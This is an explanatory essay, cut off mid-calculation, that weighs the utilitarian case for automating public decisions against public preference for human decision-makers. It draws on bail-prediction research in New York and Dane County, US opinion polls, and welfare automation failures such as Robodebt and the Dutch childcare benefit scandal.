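# Whether better accuracy can justify automating public decisions that the public wants humans to make

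## The question and the terms it turns on

A public decision is one made by a state body, or under its authority, that settles a person's rights, duties or share of a public good. Judges decide who waits in jail for trial, welfare officers decide who gets benefits, and transplant authorities decide who receives a donated kidney. All of them make mistakes, some of which ruin lives. Software can now do part of this work, and for some kinds of decisions, researchers claim it makes fewer harmful errors than people do. In polls, most people still say they want a human to decide. The dispute is over whether greater accuracy, where it is real, justifies overruling the public.

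Utilitarians judge an action by its effect on everyone's welfare added together, and they have a short argument for saying yes:

1. A public body should use whichever decision-maker, human or machine, produces the least total harm.
2. For some kinds of public decision, a machine's errors do less harm in total than the errors of officials.
3. Replacing the officials does no other harm large enough to cancel that saving.

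Conclusion: for those kinds of decision, the public body should let the machine decide.

The conclusion does not follow without the premise about other harm, because a utilitarian gives accuracy no special weight. If people stop claiming benefits because they find the machine humiliating, or if officials lose the skill to catch its faults, those harms count too. Mere public dislike of the machine also counts. But a utilitarian cannot accept that anyone's wish for a human decision-maker settles the matter regardless of the overall balance of benefit and harm.

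### An agency with 100,000 claims

Imagine a benefits agency that handles 100,000 claims a year. Its officials get 12% of them wrong and a machine would get 8% wrong, so keeping the officials means 4,000 more errors a year. Suppose for now that every error does the same harm and that nothing else changes. Anyone who wants to keep the officials then has to say what justifies the additional errors.

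The 4,000 is a net figure, so the number of people whose decisions change may be much larger. If the machine makes mistakes only on claims that officials would also have got wrong, 4,000 people gain and nobody loses. If the two sets of mistakes do not overlap, 12,000 people gain a correct decision and 8,000 others, whom an official would have treated correctly, get a wrong one. The totals are the same in both cases, so a utilitarian has no reason to care which is true, although the 8,000 people who lose out might.

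### What "accuracy" leaves open

Accuracy here means how often decisions match a stated target, such as legal eligibility or reoffending after release. Somebody has to choose the target, and the choice depends partly on the form of automation. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three forms. Programmers can translate written rules into code, as when an agency automates its eligibility rules. They can train a model to imitate officials' past decisions. Or they can train a model to predict some later outcome and base the decision on the prediction.

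Accuracy means applying the rule correctly in one of these cases, agreeing with past officials in another, and predicting events in the third. Agreement with past officials is an awkward standard for the utilitarian argument. If the target is whatever officials would have decided, then officials as a body are right by definition, and a machine can only remove the inconsistencies between them. A claim that a machine is more accurate than officials needs a target independent of their judgement. For the imaginary agency, that target is eligibility under the law, so a decision is wrong if a careful reading of the law and the facts would reverse it.

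An algorithm can also predict its target accurately without serving its purpose. The same chapter recounts work by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that a healthcare system used to pick patients for extra care. The developers had trained it to predict healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick patients of other races because they sought and received less care. The algorithm therefore underestimated how much they would benefit from extra care, even though it may have predicted spending well.

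The comparison also depends on how much each kind of error counts. The agency can wrongly deny a claim or wrongly pay one, and a family without food money is probably worse off than a treasury short by the same amount. Suppose the officials' 12,000 errors consist of 4,000 wrongful denials and 8,000 wrongful payments, while the machine's 8,000 consist of 6,000 wrongful denials and 2,000 wrongful payments. If a wrongful denial counts *w* times as much as a wrongful payment, the officials' total harm is 4,000*w* + 8,000 and the machine's is 6,000*w* + 2,000. The totals are equal when *w* is 3. The machine does less harm when *w* is lower, and the officials do less when it is higher, even though they make 50% more errors. At *w* = 5, for example, the totals are 28,000 for the officials and 32,000 for the machine.

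SNAP, the main US food-aid programme, had a national payment error rate of 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, according to USDA (2026), the federal agriculture department. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) explains that the rate measures payments against the benefit a household should have received under federal rules in a sample month. Overpayments and underpayments both count as errors, while agencies investigate fraud separately. The rate covers only households that received benefits. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* describes a separate rate for denials, terminations and suspensions.

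That other rate is far higher, at 43.81% nationally for fiscal year 2024, according to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group. State figures in USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* include 82.30% for Georgia and 21.08% for Massachusetts. FRAC treats these rates as the share of eligible people whom states wrongly turned away. This is an overstatement, because the rates also include cases where a state followed the wrong procedure in refusing an ineligible household. The two rates measure different failures, and federal law treats them differently. States with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to cover between 5% and 15% of their benefits, in most cases from as early as October 2027. FRAC complains that nothing comparable pushes states to protect access to benefits.

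An agency that bought a machine to lower its payment error rate could succeed by refusing every doubtful claim, because a household that gets nothing drops out of the payment sample. The machine would then be more accurate by the measure that carries the penalty. The New Mexico Health Care Authority has separate goals: 94% accuracy for payments, 99% for denials and terminations, and 95% of cases on time. A machine could easily do better than the staff on one of these and worse on another.

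### Advising, deciding and having the right to decide

Automation here means letting a machine's output settle a case without a human deciding it. A machine that only advises is decision support, and a person who must approve the machine's output in each case, or may overrule it, is a human in the loop. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, is testing a decision-support model that helps pick out Universal Credit claims for review, and it told reporters that staff will always make the decisions on those claims, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

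The distinction is less clear than the department suggests, because whether a system counts as automation can depend on which decision is meant. Staff decide whether to change the payment, but if they just work down the model's list, the model determines who is reviewed, and a review is itself a burden. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error.

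Decision support, in which a machine advises the official who makes the decision, can sometimes resolve the dispute. If officials with a machine's advice make fewer errors than the machine alone, the utilitarian and the public want the same thing. If not, a smaller version of the conflict remains. Suppose the agency's officials err in 10% of claims when the machine advises them. They would make 2,000 fewer errors a year than they did unaided, but because they make the final decision and sometimes overrule the machine when it is right, they would make 2,000 more than it would alone.

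People often use one word for both acceptance and legitimacy. Acceptance means that people approve of a decision-maker or put up with it, and surveys can measure it. Legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to decide. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* touches on the need for institutions to convince people that they are broadly in line with social values, and on the moral question of whether automating a given decision is justifiable at all. A decision-maker can have either one without the other. For example, an agency might hand its claims to a machine when the law doesn't allow it to, and nobody might mind, while a court might have every right to acquit a defendant whom the whole town wants in prison. Philosophers disagree about where this right comes from, and the United Arab Emirates' plan to automate half of government services gives their disagreement some urgency.

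The textbook also asks how accurate a predictive system must be to justify using it. Its example is child protection, where a typical model scores between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale on which 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Such a model wrongly flags a substantial number of families and wrongly passes over a substantial number of children. The textbook observes that it is little comfort to them that no better prediction was available. A utilitarian has to reject the question in this form, because the utilitarian argument sets no minimum standard. It implies that a model should replace an official who is less accurate, even if the model is itself poor.

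The writers also hold that a decision process can be good for reasons other than accuracy, for instance because people can understand and contest it. This is procedural value, the value of how a decision is made apart from whether its result is correct. A claimant gets some of it when she can tell an official something that the form has no box for, even if the official then decides wrongly. Utilitarians can count the comfort she takes in being able to speak. One of their main disagreements with their opponents is whether the opportunity to speak has any value beyond that comfort.

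### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 US adults, conducted between July 5 and August 1, 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on parole, priority for a medical procedure, college admission, loans or hiring. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved at all. Respondents were somewhat more open to decision support, which 34% would allow in hiring and 26% in parole. Parole is the most clearly public of the five decisions and hiring is mostly private, so respondents seem no less reluctant when the state decides.

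A market-research company recruited the respondents to fill quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, rather than sampling at random, and the researchers then reweighted the answers to match the population. People who join online panels may still differ from everyone else in ways that reweighting can't correct, so a gap of two or three points would mean little. But the gap between under 10% and a majority is much too wide to explain that way. The result doesn't look temporary either, since Rutgers University had found in the summer of 2025 that between 7% and 9% of New Jersey residents would let AI make the final decision in the same five fields.

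The researchers report no question in which the machine was more accurate than the human. Such a poll therefore cannot show whether people would still want a human to decide if they knew the machine made fewer errors, which is the crucial point for the utilitarian argument. A respondent who said no to AI on parole may have assumed that it would free the wrong people more often than a parole board does, in which case she and the utilitarian do not disagree. For public insistence to be a real problem for a utilitarian, the term has to mean a stable majority view that a human must make a given kind of decision, even after people hear that a machine makes fewer errors.

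Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 US adults, comes a little closer to measuring how much accuracy people would give up to have a human involved. Even when told that AI could outperform humans at reading medical scans, 81% preferred a combination of human and AI input to AI alone, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). But reading a scan is not a public decision, and respondents could reasonably have assumed that the combination would be the most accurate option. To measure the trade-off, an experimenter has to state the accuracy of each option and make people choose, as several survey experiments have done.

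### Three ways to read the public's insistence

Suppose a majority of the public insists that humans make the imaginary agency's decisions. How the agency should respond depends on what kind of demand this is.

The public's refusal to accept automated decisions may rest on a factual mistake. People may believe that officials make fewer errors than the machine, in which case an agency that knows otherwise should publish the figures and expect opinion to move. People certainly have a lot to learn about AI. Rutgers respondents judged 12 statements about it and got 48% right on average, and daily users got 49%. But low scores don't show that ignorance causes the refusal. If it did, better-informed people would refuse less. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reported on workshops that the British charity Nesta ran on Magic Notes, a tool that writes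 up social workers' meetings. After discussion, 74% of participants thought that the tool's benefits outweighed its risks. That is encouraging for the view that the refusal rests on a mistake, but Magic Notes only writes up meetings and doesn't make decisions about people.

The public's wish for human officials may instead be a preference. People may know the error rates and still dislike the machine. A utilitarian then gives the dislike a weight, meaning that it counts in the sum but enough benefit can outweigh it. Even a slight dislike, shared widely, could outweigh the gain in accuracy. If the agency serves a state with five million adults, the 4,000 errors come to one for every 1,250 adults, so a utilitarian would keep the officials if each adult minded the machine by more than 1/1,250 of the harm that a wrong decision does. Nobody has measured dislike that finely, and it is far from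 obvious that the distaste of people who will never file a claim should count against the interests of those who do. In Nesta's survey of over 2,000 UK adults, 46% put public support first in deciding whether to deploy AI and 18% put saving money first. This does not help much here, because the survey compared public support with saving money rather than with avoiding wrong decisions.

The public's wish may instead be a claim that anyone the state judges has a right to a human judge. Such a right would limit the agency's options, but the agency could still choose the least harmful of those that remain. It could not choose the machine, with its 8,000 errors, but it could choose officials advised by the machine, with 10,000. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73% of 2,122 American adults told Johns Hopkins University researchers they want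 a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices. However, a right to deal with a person is weaker than a right to have a person decide, and the fact that a majority wants a right doesn't show that the right exists. The 4,000 people who get a wrong answer from the officials could also make a competing claim that they were owed a correct one.

In practice, a right differs from a preference most clearly in who can give it up. If a claimant has a right to a human decision, she can presumably waive it, and the agency could offer her the more accurate machine as an option. But if what matters is the preference of five million adults, she is only one of the many people whose consent counts. The same majority may include people of all three sorts, and a single poll percentage doesn't show how many there are of each.

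Cases can help test each reading. The public is right to distrust a machine that decides worse than people do, so the records of bail decisions in New York and of several failed welfare systems matter. Survey experiments show whether people still insist on a human once they know how the machine performs, and how many errors they will accept to keep one. The claim that people have a right to a human decision is harder to test with data. It draws on religious rules about who may judge and on statutes that already require a person to decide, but it has to hold even when AI judges apply the law more consistently than human ones. Kidney allocation in the United States and exam grading in England bear on all three readings, because authorities there let a formula make decisions with serious consequences and the public had to live with the results.

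## Bail in New York: the case that a machine decides better

When police in New York City arrest someone and keep him in custody, he goes before a judge within 24 hours, according to ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021). The judge decides where he will wait while his case proceeds, not whether he is guilty or how to punish him. She can release him outright, set bail (a sum he must deposit to go free), or hold him without bail. In the 2010s the average stay in the city's jails was about two months, long enough to lose a job.

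Most American states ask bail judges to predict both whether a defendant will miss a court date and whether he will commit a new crime. New York was one of a few that told judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date. A decision that depends by law on a single prediction is an obvious candidate for automation. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, a team of economists and computer scientists, chose it for this reason, and in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) they asked whether a model could have chosen better than the judges did.

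### The data and the model

The researchers obtained records of every arrest in the city from November 2008 to November 2013. A judge had made a release decision in 758,027 of these cases. The researchers set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check, trained the model on most of the rest, and tested it on cases not used in training. Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

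The model consists of decision trees. Each tree sorts defendants through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has missed court before, and assigns the same risk to everyone who ends up on the same branch. The researchers built many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and added the results to estimate the probability that a defendant would miss court. The model used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race, ethnicity or gender. For convenience, Kleinberg and colleagues call a missed court date a "crime", so their main figures on crime in New York measure missed court dates.

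The model scored 0.707 on the scale described earlier for child-protection models, at the low end of their range. That score alone doesn't settle whether it should replace judges, because the answer also depends on how well judges rank defendants by risk. Even a poor model could improve on judges who released people at random.

Judges' decisions differed most from the model's predictions for the defendants it rated riskiest. The top 1% had an average predicted risk of missing court of 62.6%, yet judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court.

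### Outcomes that nobody observes

Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if the judge had released him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose judges jail every young man with a gang tattoo, and the records don't mention tattoos. The only young men in the model's training data are then those without tattoos. If they behave better on release than tattooed men would, a rule based on the model might release tattooed men because it underestimates their risk.

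The gap in the data runs in one direction only, however. If the model's ranking would jail someone whom a judge released, the records contain what he actually did. Kleinberg and colleagues used this as follows:

1. The judge a defendant faces depends on who is working that day. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, lenient and strict judges therefore get similar defendants.
2. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants, so the outcomes for all of those people are known.
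3. Starting from this released group, the researchers jailed additional people on paper, the riskiest first by the model's ranking, until they matched the jailing rate of a stricter group of judges.
4. They then compared the missed court dates that remained with those among the defendants of the stricter judges.

No step requires guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Jailing the same number of additional defendants in the order the model ranked them would have cut missed dates by 20.1%. Using that order, the judges' 9.9% reduction would have required jailing only 2.8 percentage points more defendants.

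This also counts against the idea that judges rank defendants well by risk but are reluctant to jail them. If that were true, a stricter judge would jail the same defendants as a lenient one, plus the next riskiest. The second group could have drawn all its additional detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from there.

When the researchers trained a model only on people released by the most lenient judges, its predictions of how often other judges' defendants missed court were about right. Those predictions would have been too low if the original model's apparent advantage had come from the lenient judges' unusual skill at spotting danger that the records miss.

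### The simulated gains

Adding detainees to a lenient judge's list can only increase the number of people jailed. To simulate a model that ranks everyone, the researchers also had to release people whom judges had jailed. They had to guess what these people would have done, and assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records.

On that assumption, the model would have cut missed court dates by 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did. If it had kept missed dates at the judges' level, it would have cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%, a reduction of about 42%. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports the two gains in the journal version (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) as up to 24.7% and 41.9%.

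The guess about jailed defendants could be badly wrong, so Kleinberg and colleagues also tried the least favourable assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The model still kept 58.3% of its reduction in missed court appearances and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, or cuts of roughly 14% and 19%. A separate analysis of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties gave similar results, though the gains were smaller than the original New York estimates. In that analysis, the model predicted whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested, and it could have cut such failures by 18.8% or jailing by 24.5%.

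This is about as good a case as a utilitarian could hope for. The law sets the goal, so judges can get a decision wrong, and court records later show whether a released defendant turned up. The result also avoids the benefits agency's problem of weighing one kind of error against another.

Of every 100,000 defendants, the judges jail 26,400, and about 11,300 of the others miss court. If the model jailed the same number, about 8,500 would miss court. It would jail about 2,800 more people who would have missed court and 2,800 fewer who would have attended. Both kinds of error would fall, so the model would do better however we weigh needless jailings against missed court dates, provided that one needless jailing is as bad as another.

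Some people would still be worse off under the change. Among the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, nearly 44% of those whom judges released came to court as required. A rule that jailed people by predicted risk would have locked them up. A utilitarian weighs their losses against the gains to the larger number who would benefit. That does not settle whether each of them, as a person, is owed more than a rule that works well on average.

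### Aims the model leaves out

A judge might look inaccurate only because she has aims other than predicting who will miss court. She might expect a man to miss court but release him because he supports three children, or expect another to attend but jail him because she thinks he is violent. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. They studied bail rather than sentencing because a sentencing judge must also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, which a model that predicts reoffending doesn't measure.

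The researchers could check some of the judges' likely aims. Judges may have worried about new crimes despite New York law, but jailing defendants by their predicted risk of missing court would also have cut re-arrests by 11.1%, and re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. Judges may also have cared about race. Racial or ethnic minorities made up 88.9% of the people they jailed, and would have made up 90.1% under the model. The researchers found that capping the model's share at the judges' level, or lower, lost almost none of the gain.

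The New York data contained nothing on jobs or families, so for these Kleinberg and colleagues relied on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, which gave eight of 16 judges guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges changed their decisions to fit the guidelines more closely. The researchers reason that the judges wouldn't have done so if they had already been pursuing their aims well. This is fairly weak evidence, since a judge might follow a guideline simply because it is official.

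Another of their results is harder to explain by hidden aims. They trained a second model to predict what judges would decide, without any data on whether defendants came to court. Jailing defendants in the order this model ranked them would have brought roughly half the improvement that the risk model did. The judges' inconsistency therefore seems to have been a large part of the problem. When something such as the defendant's manner or her own mood moved a judge away from her usual practice, her predictions apparently became worse on average.

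Ashesh Rambachan, an economist, later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated in 2024 that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report. Using a model only for the decisions in which such mistakes occurred improved on the judges' decisions, but using it for all decisions could be better or worse, depending on the assumed aims of policy. These results support automating fewer decisions than the headline figures suggest.

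### A simulation is not a deployment

The simulated gains assume that every recommendation takes effect. Kleinberg and colleagues say they did not mean to propose that algorithms make these decisions, and that courts would surely use the algorithms as decision support. The remaining gain would then depend on what officials do when they can overrule a machine.

New York City later adopted a new tool to advise judges. It awards defendants up to 25 points on eight factors and recommends whether to release them, according to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*. Its designers had to re-examine it before launch because in April 2019 state legislators barred judges from setting bail for almost all misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, though they later reversed part of this. The simulation therefore describes a system that no longer exists. The legislation was also a way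 to reduce jailing without better judges or a machine, and a utilitarian ought to include it among the options.

### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in a working court. The assessment uses nine facts about a defendant's age and record to score three risks: missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula converts the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature, with no deposit. A court employee numbered cases as they came in, and a case's number determined, in effect at random, whether the judge received the assessment, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

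*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled. The judge agreed with the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. Seeing it did not significantly change how often the judge was right.

The trial had no group of cases in which the score decided alone, so the researchers had to estimate how well it would have done. If the judge released a defendant, the defendant's later behaviour shows whether a recommendation of bail would have been unnecessary. If the judge set bail and the score also recommended it, they were right or wrong together, and the case cancels out of the comparison. The comparison is uncertain only where the judge set bail and the score recommended release. These cases made up just 9.4% of the group without the assessment. The researchers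 allowed for every possible outcome in them, which gave a range for the difference between how well the score and the judge did.

Over that whole range, following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did, for all three risks. For new violent crime, the score's total error rate was also significantly higher. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, did no better when the researchers gave it the same facts and asked it to decide, though this is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

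How bad this is for the score depends on how the two kinds of mistake are weighted. With missed court dates as the target, the judge did less harm if a needless demand for bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as releasing someone who then misses court. With new violent crime as the target, the threshold is 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data don't show whether the judge or the score did better. Many people would think a violent crime more than three times as bad as a needless demand for bail, which puts them below the second threshold. But the data didn't show the score doing better at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

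The result doesn't refute the New York study, because the New York simulation held the jailing rate equal. In Dane County, the judge demanded bail in 25.2% of the cases where the judge did not see the score, and following the score would have raised that to 36.5%. A harsher rule leads to more needless bail demands even if it ranks defendants just as well, and the county could have made the rule more lenient by changing the formula. The score is also much simpler than the New York model. Still, the trial shows that an official tool, as a court had set it up, would probably have been a harsher and no more accurate replacement for the judge.

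As *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out, there was only one judge, who may have been unusually good. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job and family. It is hard to tell how much this extra information helped. A related trial in four Utah counties may be more informative on this point, because judges there make the first decision from paper files alone. *Triage Score* (2026) notes that the researchers can therefore see everything the judge saw.

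### Where the evidence stood in 2026

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk tools have modest predictive accuracy. An earlier review they cite found that six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73, on the same scale where the New York model scored 0.707. They describe comparisons between machines and judges as mixed, and conclude that giving judges a risk score has had at most modest effects on their decisions. Most tools in use still rely on older statistical methods, and the only working example of more advanced machine learning they found was at Pennsylvania's parole board.

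The best evidence for automating bail decisions comes from a kind of model that courts have hardly used, while the kind they have used has produced disappointing results. A utilitarian can fairly reply that we should build better tools. But the claim that a machine's errors do less harm than a judge's has to be true of the machine a court would actually install, and for bail nobody has yet shown that outside a simulation.

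### Proposition 25

In 2018 California's legislature passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessment. Pretrial staff would use an assessment tool to sort most people arrested for felonies into low, medium and high risk. Low-risk defendants would go free, while high-risk defendants would stay in jail until a judge had heard their case. The bail industry, which stood to lose its business in the state, gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, Proposition 25. In November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law.

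The opponents had little in common, so this was not clearly a public verdict against machines. Bail companies wanted to keep cash bail. The California branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, feared that the scores would be biased against black and Latino defendants. Human Rights Watch opposed cash bail, but it also objected to the scores and to the power that the law gave judges to hold people before trial. That last objection was to too much human discretion, which is nearly the opposite of wanting a human to decide.

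The law on the ballot would also have left judges the final say over who stayed in jail, with decision support and some automatic releases, so voters weren't choosing between a judge and a machine. The law didn't address whether the scores would make fewer errors than the existing system, so the vote can't establish public insistence in the sense used here. A Californian who wanted to abolish cash bail but distrusted risk scores had to accept one to reject the other.

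## Welfare systems that were less accurate than claimed

Unlike New York's courts, which never adopted the model that beat their judges in a study, several governments have installed automated systems in their welfare agencies. Some of these systems did far worse than their sponsors had promised, and benefit recipients were often the first to notice. Their objections suggest that people may resist a machine because the claims made for it are false. People who make the utilitarian argument often overlook this possibility.

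### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to look for overpaid benefits and demand the money back. It used a rule that programmers had written into code, not machine learning, and the rule was wrong.

A recipient's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight, and she had to report her earnings every fortnight. The tax office held figures for what employers had paid her over longer periods. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, set out how the system used those figures when, as a federal judge, he approved a settlement for its victims:

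1. The system divided a person's earnings in the tax records evenly over the fortnights under review.
2. It compared this average with what she had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the average implied an overpayment, it sent her a letter asking her to confirm or correct the figures.
4. If she didn't reply, or couldn't explain the difference, it assumed that she had earned the average in every fortnight, calculated a debt and demanded payment.

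Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then leaves her job to study. From January to June she earns nothing and receives a student benefit of A$500 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight. She truthfully reports earnings of zero and gets the right amount.

Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so her tax record shows A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would lose A$425 of the benefit and keep A$75. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$425 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

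These figures are invented, but something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for the first half of the tax year and claimed a student benefit in the second. Her test case led the government to concede in 2019.

Averaging works only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and few recipients did. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed official data for a public inquiry and summarised the results in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation. Among recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over the year was under 3% for youth payments, around 5% for the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of the others had periods when their income was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

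Recipients could clear themselves by sending in payslips and bank statements, but they sometimes needed records from several years earlier. Automation had cut officials' work investigating mismatches by shifting much of it to recipients, who might no longer have the paperwork.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It argued in court that some of these people had in fact been overpaid, although it had no valid basis for the sums it demanded. Because it withdrew all the debts based on averaging, the totals show how much it demanded unlawfully but not how many people owed nothing.

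### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), for which Whiteford had worked, reported in July 2023. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes its account of how the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 repeated that new legislation would be needed. By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely said that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

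The inquiry also concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal that hears appeals against official decisions had rejected averaging about 29 times, but the government kept using it and did not appeal to a court to settle whether it was legal. The responsible minister, Alan Tudge, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the inquiry called an abuse of power.

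The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results. It also called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese repeated in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* when he received the report. Services Australia, which runs the payments, no longer uses averaging, according to its *Information about income apportionment*.

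The government paid A$112 million in the 2021 settlement, on top of refunds. The inquiry then made public documents that supported a new claim that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was lawful. No court has tried that claim, but in June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

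A utilitarian doesn't have to defend Robodebt, because the utilitarian case for automation assumes that a machine's errors do less harm than officials' errors, and Robodebt's errors did not. The case matters because the government told its own Cabinet and the public that the system was sound. For more than four years, people who relied on those assurances would have misjudged whether the system or officials did less harm.

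### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, and accused many of them of fraud. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. An algorithm caused only part of the harm, although critics of automation often cite the case.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score benefit applications for the risk that they were incorrect, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that officials got no explanation for high scores. The model therefore had a discriminatory effect on who came under suspicion.

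The authority based the size of the penalty on its reading of the law, a reading the highest administrative court long accepted. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs could lose the whole benefit, even if the missing sum was small. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Officials added to the harm by treating paperwork mistakes as fraud and, when they suspected a childcare agency, by stopping payments to whole groups of parents.

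With a perfectly accurate model, parents who had made small mistakes would still have faced ruin because of that penalty. The scandal is also poor evidence that human decisions protect people, since officials handled the cases the model flagged.

### Home care in Arkansas

In 2016, to save money, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using a formula instead of visiting nurses to decide how much home care disabled residents needed. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, recount that the formula reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people spent hours alone without access to food, medicine or a toilet. By their account, nearly half of recipients were worse off.

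When recipients sued, officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked. They had missed errors that the recipients' side found, and they often lacked the expertise to catch them. A court ordered the department to stop using the formula.

The law professors Calo and Citron argue that American legislatures give agencies power because agencies are supposed to have expertise and be able to adapt to circumstances. They conclude that an agency gives up the qualities that made its power legitimate when it adopts a system that it doesn't understand and that leaves its staff no discretion. They think government can still use technology, but that agencies should choose tools that add to their expertise.

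A utilitarian could answer that legislatures value expertise because it leads to good decisions, so an accurate formula would give them what they wanted. That is reasonable where someone can check the formula's accuracy. Court records show whether a person missed a hearing, but no such record later shows how many hours of care a person needed. If the officials could not recognise the formula's mistakes either, they had no grounds for saying that it made fewer than the nurses did.

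The mistakes can also change the law unintentionally. Calo and Citron describe a benefits system in Colorado that applied more than 900 rules the public had never had a chance to comment on. It refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to state law. When a programmer misreads a rule, the error affects every case until somebody notices, rather than only the cases one official handles.

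### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. Caseworkers had been choosing which welfare applications needed a closer look, and the city's Smart Check model was meant to make that choice. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, published in MIT Technology Review after a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

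The city chose a model whose scores people could trace to particular facts about an applicant, and it excluded nationality, gender and age from the inputs. When tests on past cases showed that the model still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, the developers adjusted the weight of cases in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared. The city also consulted outside experts and its Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients and their advocates.

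The council opposed the project. Its members feared discrimination and questioned whether the city had a problem that justified treating applicants with this much suspicion. The city went ahead with a pilot on live applications in 2023.

The model flagged more applicants than the caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications with problems. The bias also returned in a different form, as the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The city ended the project that November.

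The council was right to resist, though the evidence that it foresaw the problem is mixed, because the bias that appeared in the pilot was not the one people had mainly feared. Some of the council's objections would also have applied to a model that worked, because applicants can resent being suspected however accurate the model is.

### Public resistance as evidence

The imaginary benefits agency knew that its machine erred in 8% of claims, against 12% for its officials. An actual agency would have only somebody's claim about the machine, perhaps from the firm selling it. Suppose that if the claim is false, the machine really errs in 20%. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the machine's expected error rate in per cent is

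8*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 − 12*p*.

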